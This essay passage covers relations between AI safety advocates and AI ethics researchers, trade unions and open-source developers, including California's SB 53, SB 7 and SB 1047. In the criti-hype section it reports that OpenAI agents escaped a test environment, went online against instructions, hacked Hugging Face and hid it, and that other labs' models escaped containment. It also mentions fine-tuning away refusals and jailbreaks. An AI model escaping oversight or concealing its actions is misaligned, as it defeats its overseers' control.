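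Each paper received a score from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* measures how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, and *integration* measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes. In radical confrontation, a paper attacks or rejects the other field's approach. In compartmentalized coexistence, it puts both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. In critical bridging, it combines the concerns and states the disagreements, and in disengagement it does neither.

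| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 96% | about 95% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, most of them probably because of ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal to engage", but they give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field, whatever the reason. Someone measuring bias in a loan model has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence, nor does someone making an image classifier resist tampering need to discuss racial justice. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with this kind of technical robustness, and none of the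 bridging or confrontational papers did.

The remaining papers are more informative, though there are only 163. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (26 against 6). Some argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others that talk of future threats obscures present harms. Safety papers were more likely to be bridging (38 against 21).

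The reliability of these numbers depends on the scoring, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did with a language model, GPT-6 Luna. It read the full text of all but 19 papers, which they excluded from this part of the study. They then scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly poor agreement.

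They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of the changes surely corrected human mistakes. But raters who have read the model's reasons are no longer independent of it, so the first pair of figures is a better guide to the method's reliability.

The difference in confrontation is large enough to remain despite a fair number of classification errors, but reclassifying a handful of papers could make the difference in bridging statistically insignificant. The model may also have missed some bridging papers. The human check covered only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers the model classified as disengaged. If 1% of those classifications were wrong, the model missed about 34 papers, and a random sample of 100 would have more than a one in three chance of including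 none of them.

About 40% of safety papers mentioned ethics, while 25% of ethics papers mentioned safety. Among papers that mentioned the other field, bridging was about equally common, at 5.4% for safety and 4.8% for ethics. Safety researchers' apparent lead in bridging therefore comes mainly from mentioning ethics more often. Most of these mentions were superficial, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers can use the other field's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing what they do.

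The sources of the papers may partly explain why they differ in how confrontational they are. The ethics conferences publish social criticism alongside technical work, while much of the safety collection is engineering. Safety researchers who dislike AI ethics may say so on forums such as LessWrong, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not include. A confrontational paper is also not necessarily uncooperative, since an ethics researcher who argues carefully that a fear is unfounded has at least read about it.

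When the fields do engage with each other, the topic is most often whose values an AI system should follow. Moral reasoning was a subject of 31% of the bridging papers, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to an ethical question. Confrontational papers are about whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target at all.

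Both sides also have doubts about testing. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks come with no definition of what they are supposed to measure, and safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect truthfulness may only be detecting words like "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for bringing the two sides together is a joint account of what tests can prove. They also suggest studying how one side's safeguards affect the other's concerns, since methods for reducing toxic language have sometimes biased models against marginalized groups.

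### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) brings AI safety and AI ethics together at an annual conference. In July 2026, it published a study in its proceedings in which Roytburg and Miller criticized the divide between the two fields and pointed out that IASEAI's own call for papers tended to put them in separate tracks. They suggested joint tracks, mixed panels of reviewers, and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together.

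Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), recruiting mainly through that year's IASEAI conference. Their main question was why so little research on AI's harms involves human participants, but several interviewees also talked about relations between the fields.

Interviewees welcomed conferences like IASEAI but felt that safety still had more influence there than ethics. "The safety groups have money and presence," said a governance researcher. Another interviewee, who studies AI's social effects, thought that attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are two people's impressions, and Bo and colleagues did not count speakers, papers or sponsors. But the complaint is consistent with the difference in funding between the fields, and both interviewees cared enough about bridging to take part in the study.

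The survey gives some reason to hope that relations have improved since the quarrels of 2023. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate four possible harms from AI, including biased decisions and human extinction. Participants rated these two as greater risks than the other two, and researchers from different disciplines hardly differed on how serious the harms were. But people who attend a conference on safe *and* ethical AI are likely to take both kinds of harm seriously already.

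Technical researchers and researchers of AI's social effects differed more over methods. The technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people directly and worked across disciplines less often. One interviewee said finding experts in human-centered AI was not easy. Another argued that social scientists should approach safety researchers too, instead of waiting for an invitation.

Some of the obstacles were about status. A doctoral student in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she feared colleagues would think she was "just here because I'm a woman". Her fear resembles Whittaker's complaint about who is taken seriously, but it concerns a research group's view of certain methods. Nothing suggests that safety advocates were responsible for it.

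Money was another obstacle. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Bo and colleagues want funders to allow for this difference, and they mention OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as programmes that mainly funded technical work. Safety funders could easily pay for some of these studies, and their own field needs the results, since interviewees across disciplines wanted more evidence about AI's effects on people.

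### How far each side cooperated

In the public quarrels of 2023, ethics researchers had the better case about how the Future of Life Institute cited their work. The institute used their paper to support a claim they rejected, and its president defended the citation instead of correcting it. The institute handled their work carelessly, but it considered their aims to at least some extent. It said clearly that present harms matter, and it could point to policies it had supported.

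Ethics researchers cooperated in part. The *Stochastic Parrots* team said in its statement that it agreed with some of the letter's proposals, which gave the institute something to build on. But Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged," and Whittaker speculated that Hinton had selfish motives, which made cooperation harder. People who have lost their jobs for speaking out can hardly be expected to sound calm, but safety researchers who had never worked at Google or met Hinton also read those remarks.

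In published research, safety authors are somewhat more cooperative. They mention AI ethics more often than ethics authors mention safety, and they rarely attack it. This restraint is easy for them, however, because a well-funded field can ignore its critics, while a poorer one may have to be confrontational to get attention. Mentioning a field in passing also falls far short of sharing credit with its researchers.

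Few people on either side did much to connect the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that did so, fewer than 2% of the total, and the share would still be small if their method had missed half of them. Safety advocates were better placed to improve relations because they had more money and invitations to offer. Ethics researchers had no grants to share, but they could have engaged more often with the safety research they criticised.

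## Relations with trade unions

On 30 October 2023, two days before the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 member unions represent 5.5 million workers, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The TUC listed the AFL-CIO and the main European and international union federations among the signatories, along with Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

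The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called it a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from AI systems, and said the makers of those systems wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that for millions of people the danger was being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said it shouldn't just be "tech bros and politicians" who shaped the future of AI.

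### Who left the unions out

The UK government set the summit's five objectives and decided whom to invite. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the event, announced that the small venue limited attendance to 100 people, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. He denied wanting to "pull up the drawbridge" and said the aim was to scrutinise companies building potentially dangerous systems, UKTN (2023) reported. Sunak said people need not lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised, Computer Weekly reported.

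The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 46 academic and civil society bodies and about 40 companies and industry groups, but no trade union. Safety advocates were well represented, with the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy all on the list. It also includes the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as AI Now and Mozilla, which had both signed the letter. The signatories' complaint was therefore stronger about workers, whom the government had left out, than about civil society in general.

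Safety advocates had helped to define the summit's subject, although they did not choose the guests, and the letter's organisers blamed the government and the companies instead. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reserved places for people who had "already done thinking in this area". On catastrophic risk, that mostly meant safety researchers and AI companies, so a union official who had spent years on scheduling software would probably not have qualified. The safety groups with places could have asked the government to invite the TUC, but any that did were unsuccessful.

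### Two California bills

Unions and safety groups had a better chance to help each other in California, where the legislature passed a bill from each side in September 2025. The safety bill, SB 53, was a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. It makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Two of its three sponsors, Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, campaign on AI safety.

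The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's service employees' union (SEIU) and a council of iron workers' unions supported a California AI safety bill, alongside the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and Anthropic (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The unions got fairly little in return. Labor organisations would have three of the 14 seats on a body planning a public computing cluster, and the plan had to consider how to employ existing public workers. The bill also protected whistleblowers, but only employees whose job was to deal with serious safety risks, and late amendments removed contractors. It did not address layoffs or surveillance at work.

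The unions had their own bill, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the Federation sponsored. It would have required employers to tell workers when software was helping to make decisions about their pay, hours or discipline, and barred employers from relying on software alone to fire anyone. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists 55 supporters, none of which sponsored SB 53 or works mainly on catastrophic risk. Only the Federation, SEIU and the advocacy group TechEquity Action supported both bills. The bills' opponents overlapped more, since six of the nine business groups that opposed SB 53 or demanded changes to it also opposed SB 7.

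Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The press release quoted the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on the state's leadership in innovation and safety (California Governor's Office, 2025). About two weeks later, Newsom vetoed SB 7. He objected that the bill would require employers to give notice of "even the most innocuous tools" and bar them from relying mainly on customer ratings, and he wanted to see first how new privacy regulations worked.

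Safety groups had some reason not to endorse SB 7. More than 60 organisations opposed it, including associations of hospitals, grocers and car washes, and a safety group that endorsed it might have made new opponents just as its own bill reached the governor. A few more endorsements would probably not have saved SB 7, because Newsom objected to its drafting. But unions supported SB 53 despite having no special knowledge of frontier models. Wiener voted for SB 7, so at least one important ally of the safety groups saw no conflict between the two bills.

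The Federation tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which requires human oversight when employers use software to help discipline or fire people. It passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to Senator McNerney's office. On 30 September Newsom signed a group of workplace AI bills that the Federation had sponsored (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). The new laws also ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the use of AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Unions and safety groups each won a law the year after a veto, which may be one reason neither felt much need to bargain with the other.

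### A letter to Congress and a call for a pause

Some safety groups supported labor at the federal level. In 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Economic Policy Institute and two other groups organized a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of any AI law. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for rules on advanced models, signed it alongside the AFL-CIO, the teachers' union AFT and SEIU. The Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* lists all the signatories.

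The signatories wanted a national minimum of protection that states could exceed. Safety groups needed that too, because SB 53 is a state law and President Trump had issued an order meant to block state AI rules. They therefore gave up little by signing, but they still clearly endorsed worker protections, which are not their main concern. In return, some unions endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a broad statement on keeping AI under human control.

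Unions have also called for a pause on AI development, a demand that many people associate with safety advocates. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the leaders of many of the largest American unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs". According to Futurism, they renewed Sanders's call for a pause until there were safety nets for workers who lost their jobs.

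A safety advocate could support that pause, but would want a different condition for ending it. Congress could satisfy the unions with generous unemployment insurance and retraining while researchers still had no reliable way to control a more powerful model. Or researchers could solve the control problem first, and companies could then use safe, obedient systems to replace millions of people. If unions and safety advocates campaign together for a pause without agreeing on when it should end, one group will probably want to lift it while the other still thinks it is essential.

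### Electricians, teachers and nurses

A safety advocate can't win over labor with a single offer, because unions want incompatible things. They disagree most openly about data centers.

The building trades need data center work. Private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo. The electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices to build data centers, and in April the building trades announced a labor agreement for an Oracle and OpenAI campus in Michigan. An advocate who wanted these unions' support would have to oppose construction moratoriums, or at least take no position on them, and push instead for regulation of what companies do with the data centers. The iron workers' support for SB 53 suggests that this approach can work, since requiring companies to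 publish safety plans doesn't eliminate construction jobs.

Working with electricians' unions would be much harder for an advocate who wants to stop companies from training more powerful models. Companies would still need data centers to run their existing models, but they would probably build fewer. She should tell the electricians this before they hear it from OpenAI, and offer to support public construction projects that would replace some of the lost work.

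Teachers present a different problem because the AFT has a training partnership with AI companies. Its president, Weingarten, appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled a bill for a national moratorium on data centers, but she does not support the moratorium. Safety advocates would have to accept that teachers will use AI and that the union will keep working with the companies. They could hardly object to the union's ties, since so many of their own friends and donors have ties to the same companies. They could ask the union to use its access to press for stronger safeguards, particularly for children.

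Other unions back the moratorium bill, which would pause data center construction until Congress sets federal safeguards. According to The Real News Network, its supporters include National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants. Jamie Brown, a leader of the nurses' union, called the boom a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. An AI safety advocate who joined these unions would have to campaign on those issues as well as her own, and would lose the electricians' support. The AFL-CIO's leaders have avoided choosing between the unions by declining to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose data centers near their homes.

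Other unions are mainly concerned with what employers do with AI. According to The Star's *US labour unions fight to contain AI disruption* (2025), the Teamsters have sought laws to limit automation. Jon Schleuss, who leads the journalists' union NewsGuild, thinks the only meaningful limits on AI at work come from contracts. But nearly 90% of American workers have no union to negotiate one, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Supporting these unions properly would mean supporting workers' power to organise and bargain over AI, whether or not the system is dangerous. A safety group that did so could lose some of its Republican and business allies.

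### The criti-hype objection

Some writers on the left distrust warnings about extinction altogether. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company boasts that its product will transform the world, and a critic accepts the boast but presents it as a threat, so both tell the public that the product is immensely powerful. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case about existential risk in *The AI Con* (2025), where they describe AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete.

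The British socialist writer Richard Seymour gave a fuller version in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may say it has a "goal" because the word helps them predict what it will do. But people who tell stories about extinction treat this figure of speech as a real inner cause, which can then produce new goals such as staying switched on. Seymour doesn't think they are lying, but he thinks their fears make their work seem supremely important, attract investment, and give them a reason to carry on, since someone less careful would otherwise build the same thing.

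LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that companies use the threat of replacement to make employees accept harder work and lower pay. Some companies that claimed to have replaced people with AI later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. Hanna, interviewed by Hayes in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (2026), calls AI "a cudgel against the working class." On this view, a safety advocate who announces that AI will soon do every office job helps employers in wage negotiations.

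Leigh Phillips (2026) answered the general objection in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in Jacobin the day after Seymour's article. He grants that Silicon Valley has sold a lot of nonsense, including the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing. But he argues that a real danger can follow false alarms, as it does in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". A swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment, gone online against instructions, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped containment during tests. Phillips adds that many of the people asking for precautions have no AI to sell, including Andrew Bailey, the head of the Bank of England, who fears that AI could endanger the banking system.

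Phillips argues more convincingly than Seymour about whether AI is dangerous. It made no difference to Hugging Face whether the agents had goals or only behaved as if they did. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. But the escapes don't establish that AI will develop lasting aims that lead it to kill everyone, and neither do Bailey's comments, which were about banks. Phillips says that people can take the dangers seriously without finding extinction especially plausible. His evidence makes a strong case for government oversight but a weaker one for the forecasts Seymour was attacking.

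Employers can exaggerate what AI does even if AI is dangerous. Unions, in turn, could underestimate it. If a union assures its members that AI can't do their jobs and is wrong, it will have bargained for the wrong protections. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, who are themselves critical of AI, call dismissing it as hype "dangerously inadequate". Safety advocates can help by saying which tasks a system has done and how well, and by publicly correcting employers who claim more.

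The objection seems more common among writers than among union leaders, who tend to treat AI as powerful. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said in April that unions were there "to sound the alarms". According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, labor has begun to engage with what AI might mean, while the wider left has largely refused to. A caption above Phillips's article in Jacobin calls for a "pincer movement" of labor power and state regulation, without treating whistleblowers as tech bros or construction workers as class traitors.

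### More signatures than joint work

So far, unions and safety groups have mostly endorsed each other's bills and letters rather than deciding together what to ask for, as partners would. In California, unions gave more support than they received. No union sponsored SB 53, no safety group sponsored SB 7 or SB 947, and labor and economic policy groups led the letter to Congress. Labor's three seats on the computing body came closest to shared control. The two sides may have worked together more than lists of supporters show, since the lists leave out private advice and strategy calls, but the bills contain little sign of it.

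Unions and AI safety advocates could usefully work together. NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can't Keep Up With AI* reports that leaders at the AFL-CIO's 2026 convention said they were playing whack-a-mole with a technology that moved faster than they could. Safety researchers could test the software that employers want to install and help union negotiators understand the results. Unions could help in return, because they know far more than safety groups do about protecting people who speak up at work.

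Safety groups and unions could start by seeking to restore the protection for contractors that legislators cut from SB 53. Without it, outside auditors and people hired to look for dangerous behaviour in companies' models have no protection under the law if they report what they find. Safety groups need their information, and unions have spent more than a century fighting employers who punish workers for complaining.

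## Relations with open-source developers

Unions and safety groups can often add each other's demands to a bill without giving up their own. This is harder for safety advocates and open-source developers, because they disagree about whether to publish the weights of powerful models. Publication can't be undone, which safety advocates fear and open-source developers value as protection against a few companies controlling AI.

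### A release nobody can undo

A company that keeps a model's weights private can watch how customers use the model, block those who abuse it, and fix or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The company gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. People who download them can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

Developers who build on open weights value the supplier's loss of control. The supplier can't cut them off or change the model overnight, and outside researchers can examine it closely. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that some safety measurements need the probabilities behind a model's answers, which companies selling closed models often withhold. They also cite the US cybersecurity agency's view that publishing security tools generally helps defenders more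 than attackers. That view is more reassuring about software, which defenders can patch quickly, than about a new biological virus.

Safety advocates and open-source developers can't settle their dispute by being courteous, because a release can't be both permanent and revocable. If a company could disable a terrorist's copy of a model, it could also disable a competitor's or a dissident's. Richard Ngo counts withholding weights among the safety community's power-seeking habits, and an open-source developer may distrust an advocate's motive for withholding them, however politely the advocate explains it.

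The two sides also disagree about probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model now instead of in a year brings the world 10 units of benefit, and that waiting would reveal whether the model could help cause a disaster that does 2,000 units of harm. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% expects 20 units of harm from publishing now and would wait, while someone who puts it at 0.1% expects 2 and would publish. The second person may also think that leaving power concentrated for another year is itself harmful.

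By consulting open-source developers, safety advocates can learn which objections are to regulation itself and which are to a badly worded clause. Developers raised both kinds of objection to California's SB 1047 in 2024.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco became interested in AI risk partly through salons where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which tells the supporters' side largely from anonymous sources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) names three sponsors, none of them an open-source organisation: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group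 that wanted a public computing cluster, and the bill included one.

Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, as did Anthropic after Wiener adopted many of its suggestions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which counts against the theory that big AI companies designed the bill to shut out smaller rivals.

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model that existed in June 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan, publishing a redacted version.

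Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

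For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training ($10 million on a $100 million model). For later violations, it could have sought up to 30%.

### Why developers of open models feared it

The duty of care also covered copies and modified versions of a model. A company that published weights would therefore have had to take reasonable care over how strangers might modify them, even though it could not monitor their use the way a company selling access can.

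Staff of the Assembly committee saw the problem in June. The original developer would have remained responsible for a modified model unless someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. But much smaller changes can matter. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The company said fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens:

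200,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1 ÷ 65,000,000

A developer would therefore have had to guard against modifications ranging from a tiny amount of extra text to an enormous new training run. The staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible", although they thought the bill's requirements overall were not onerous.

Dean Ball, a policy writer and early critic of the bill, made further objections in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He thought people could trick nearly any existing model into giving instructions for a cyberattack, depending on how precise a court required the instructions to be. Developers would also have had to tell the attorney general every year how their safety plans might fall short. Ball thought this amounted to making publishers of open weights admit every year that their models were less secure than closed ones.

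Ball also argued that open-source software had flourished because its developers could disclaim liability. The bill's text supported his concern, since it voided contract terms that waived liability for violating it. Kohler and Klaus (2024) give the best answer to him in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Developers already have a duty under ordinary injury law to take reasonable care, so the bill would mostly have clarified that duty. A software licence also can't waive the rights of a stranger whom the software injures. But the bill would have let the state enforce the duty with fines, which could make a cautious company less willing to publish.

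Most hobbyists would never have spent enough to fall under the bill, but many of them depended on companies that might. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported opponents' fear that Meta would close its models to reduce its liability, and that start-ups that could not afford to train their own would be left with nothing. This was probably the most realistic objection, because Meta could have avoided much of the legal risk just by keeping its weights private.

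### The kill switch

The best-known objection to the bill was that it would require developers to build a kill switch into open models. According to Astral Codex Ten, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the kill switch would effectively destroy the open-source AI community. Nancy Pelosi relied on Li's authority in opposing the bill. The definition of a "full shutdown" changed as the bill went through the legislature.

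| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Copies that others had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June 2024 changes | The model and its copies on machines held by the developer or by a computing cluster's operator | Exempt if users got them under a standard licence that nobody negotiated |
| June 2024 | Training, the model, and any copies or modified versions the developer controlled | Exempt |
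| Final bill | Training, and only those models, copies and modified versions the developer controlled | Exempt |

The kill-switch claim was false for the final bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly reported that the bill would have required companies to be able to turn off only models they directly controlled. Critics had more reason to worry in the spring, when the wording mentioned machines that the developer did not own and the exemption for downloaded copies was in legal language that the California Chamber of Commerce called unnecessarily difficult to interpret. Kohler and Klaus also think the first version used unfamiliar legal language with potentially far-reaching effects on open models.

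One remaining shutdown duty could have affected people running open models. It required operators of computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, along with any models that customer was running. Very few open-source developers rent that much.

In July 2024, Wiener (2024) wrote to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator to complain about two claims he said were false: that developers would go to prison for failing to anticipate harms, and that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases. The first version did include penalties for perjury, but perjury is lying under oath, so they would not have applied to a developer who made an honest mistake. The claim about a ban was also exaggerated, but critics had a fair point that the bill might discourage companies from publishing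 their most powerful models.

### When open-source developers had a say

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), he reminded readers that he had published a detailed outline the previous September to gather feedback. He invited them to help improve the bill and promised a town hall. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 the same month, so for many developers the invitation came when the bill was already far along in the legislature.

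Open-source developers could have responded to the outline, but few programmers follow legislative proposals in California. The sponsors could easily have found developers to consult. In October 2023, about a month after the outline appeared, Mozilla and Columbia University organised an open letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety, which more than 1,800 people signed.

Wiener substantially changed SB 1047 after developers objected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improved, this could have included quite cheap models, until a minimum training cost of $100 million ruled them out. In June an Assembly committee gave the open-source community a seat on the board overseeing the law, and the final bill kept it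 as one of nine seats.

In August, Wiener added a permanent $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less than that on modifying an existing model would have no obligations as a developer, and no agency could lower the figure. The fine-tuning rule also had a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $30 million if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. The new minimum would therefore have mattered only once computing prices fell by more than two thirds. It would then have kept start-ups from becoming regulated developers merely because computing was cheaper.

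This amendment helped people who modify open models more than companies that publish them. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, a summary by thezvi, who supported the bill, the original developer was still responsible below the minimum. The amendment did little to reassure anyone who feared that Meta would stop publishing weights.

Earlier consultation might have changed the minds of Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three leading organisations in open-source AI. In a joint letter to Wiener on 8 August, they supported responsible development and thanked his team for engaging with them, but said the bill still needed work to avoid harming the open-source community. If such groups had been involved from the start, the first version could have had the clearer shutdown wording that legislators adopted in June.

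Andreessen Horowitz would probably have opposed the bill anyway. Wiener said in July that he had received no detailed proposals from the firm. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in August that the bill would hinder innovation and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Ball's position was less fixed. He had hoped for a compromise and thought Anthropic's suggestions were sensible. But after seeing the amended bill, he admitted that part of his reaction might be discomfort with *any* compromise on a bill he considered fundamentally flawed.

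Earlier consultation might still have left the venture capital firm with fewer allies. Its complaints about regulation are easy to dismiss on their own, but much harder to dismiss when respected open-source groups are also worried. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is", which suggests he had not expected the open-source dispute to become so bitter.

The concessions also lost him some goodwill elsewhere. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote in *California SB 1047* that their Transparency Coalition had admired the bill's core ideas in February, but by August they thought the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. Their complaint that the attorney general could now sue only after a model caused harm was overstated, since the final bill allowed fines for an imminent threat to public safety and court orders to stop violations. But the attorney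 general had lost some power to punish careless developers before harm occurred.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He agreed that California could not wait for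 a catastrophe before acting, called the bill "well-intentioned", and did not criticise its backers' conduct.

Newsom did not mention open source, but Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a large online audience, celebrated the veto as a win for it. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), he argued that the bill rested on science fiction and wrongly regulated the technology instead of its applications. He thanked Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, an advocate of open research. He also thanked several investors with money at stake in the campaign for open source, including Marc Andreessen and his colleague Martin Casado.

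Regulating applications makes sense for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because the state can inspect and fine the bank. It works badly against terrorists who fine-tune a downloaded model, since, as Astral Codex Ten points out, they are unlikely to comply with California's regulations. Newsom's warning about small models was also awkward for open-source developers because, if taken seriously, it would justify regulating the inexpensive models that many of them publish.

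According to the blog, Newsom probably didn't mean it, since opponents had feared that small models would be regulated and supporters had promised to avoid this. It suggests that donors such as the investor Ron Conway may have influenced him, but its evidence is circumstantial.

It also uses share prices to argue that the bill would have done little damage. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI companies' shares by about a third of whatever losses investors expected the bill to cause. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is a reasonable argument against predictions of disaster for the industry, but it shows little about open source, because the four companies did not include Meta, whose releases were most at stake, and share prices don't measure effects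 on hobbyists.

### The Columbia Convening

Seven weeks after the veto, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 people to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. François and colleagues list participants from companies that publish open weights, including Meta and Mistral, and from Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. AI ethics was also well represented, by Deb Raji of Mozilla, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute.

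None of SB 1047's sponsors is on the meeting's attendee list, nor is the Future of Life Institute. A few people from nearby fields attended, including David Krueger, a researcher who has long worried about losing control of AI; Robert Reich of the US government's AI Safety Institute; and Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind. The meeting therefore had some expertise on severe risks but no organisation that campaigns about them. It would have been a good place for the two sides to talk after months of arguing through open letters.

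The participants agreed on five areas for research. They wanted the communities that AI affects to help design safety tools, and they wanted filters for harmful content to work in more languages and media. They also called for a clearer map of the available open-source safety tools, for safeguards on AI agents, and for attention to harms that existing lists of risks leave out, such as military uses and damage to the environment.

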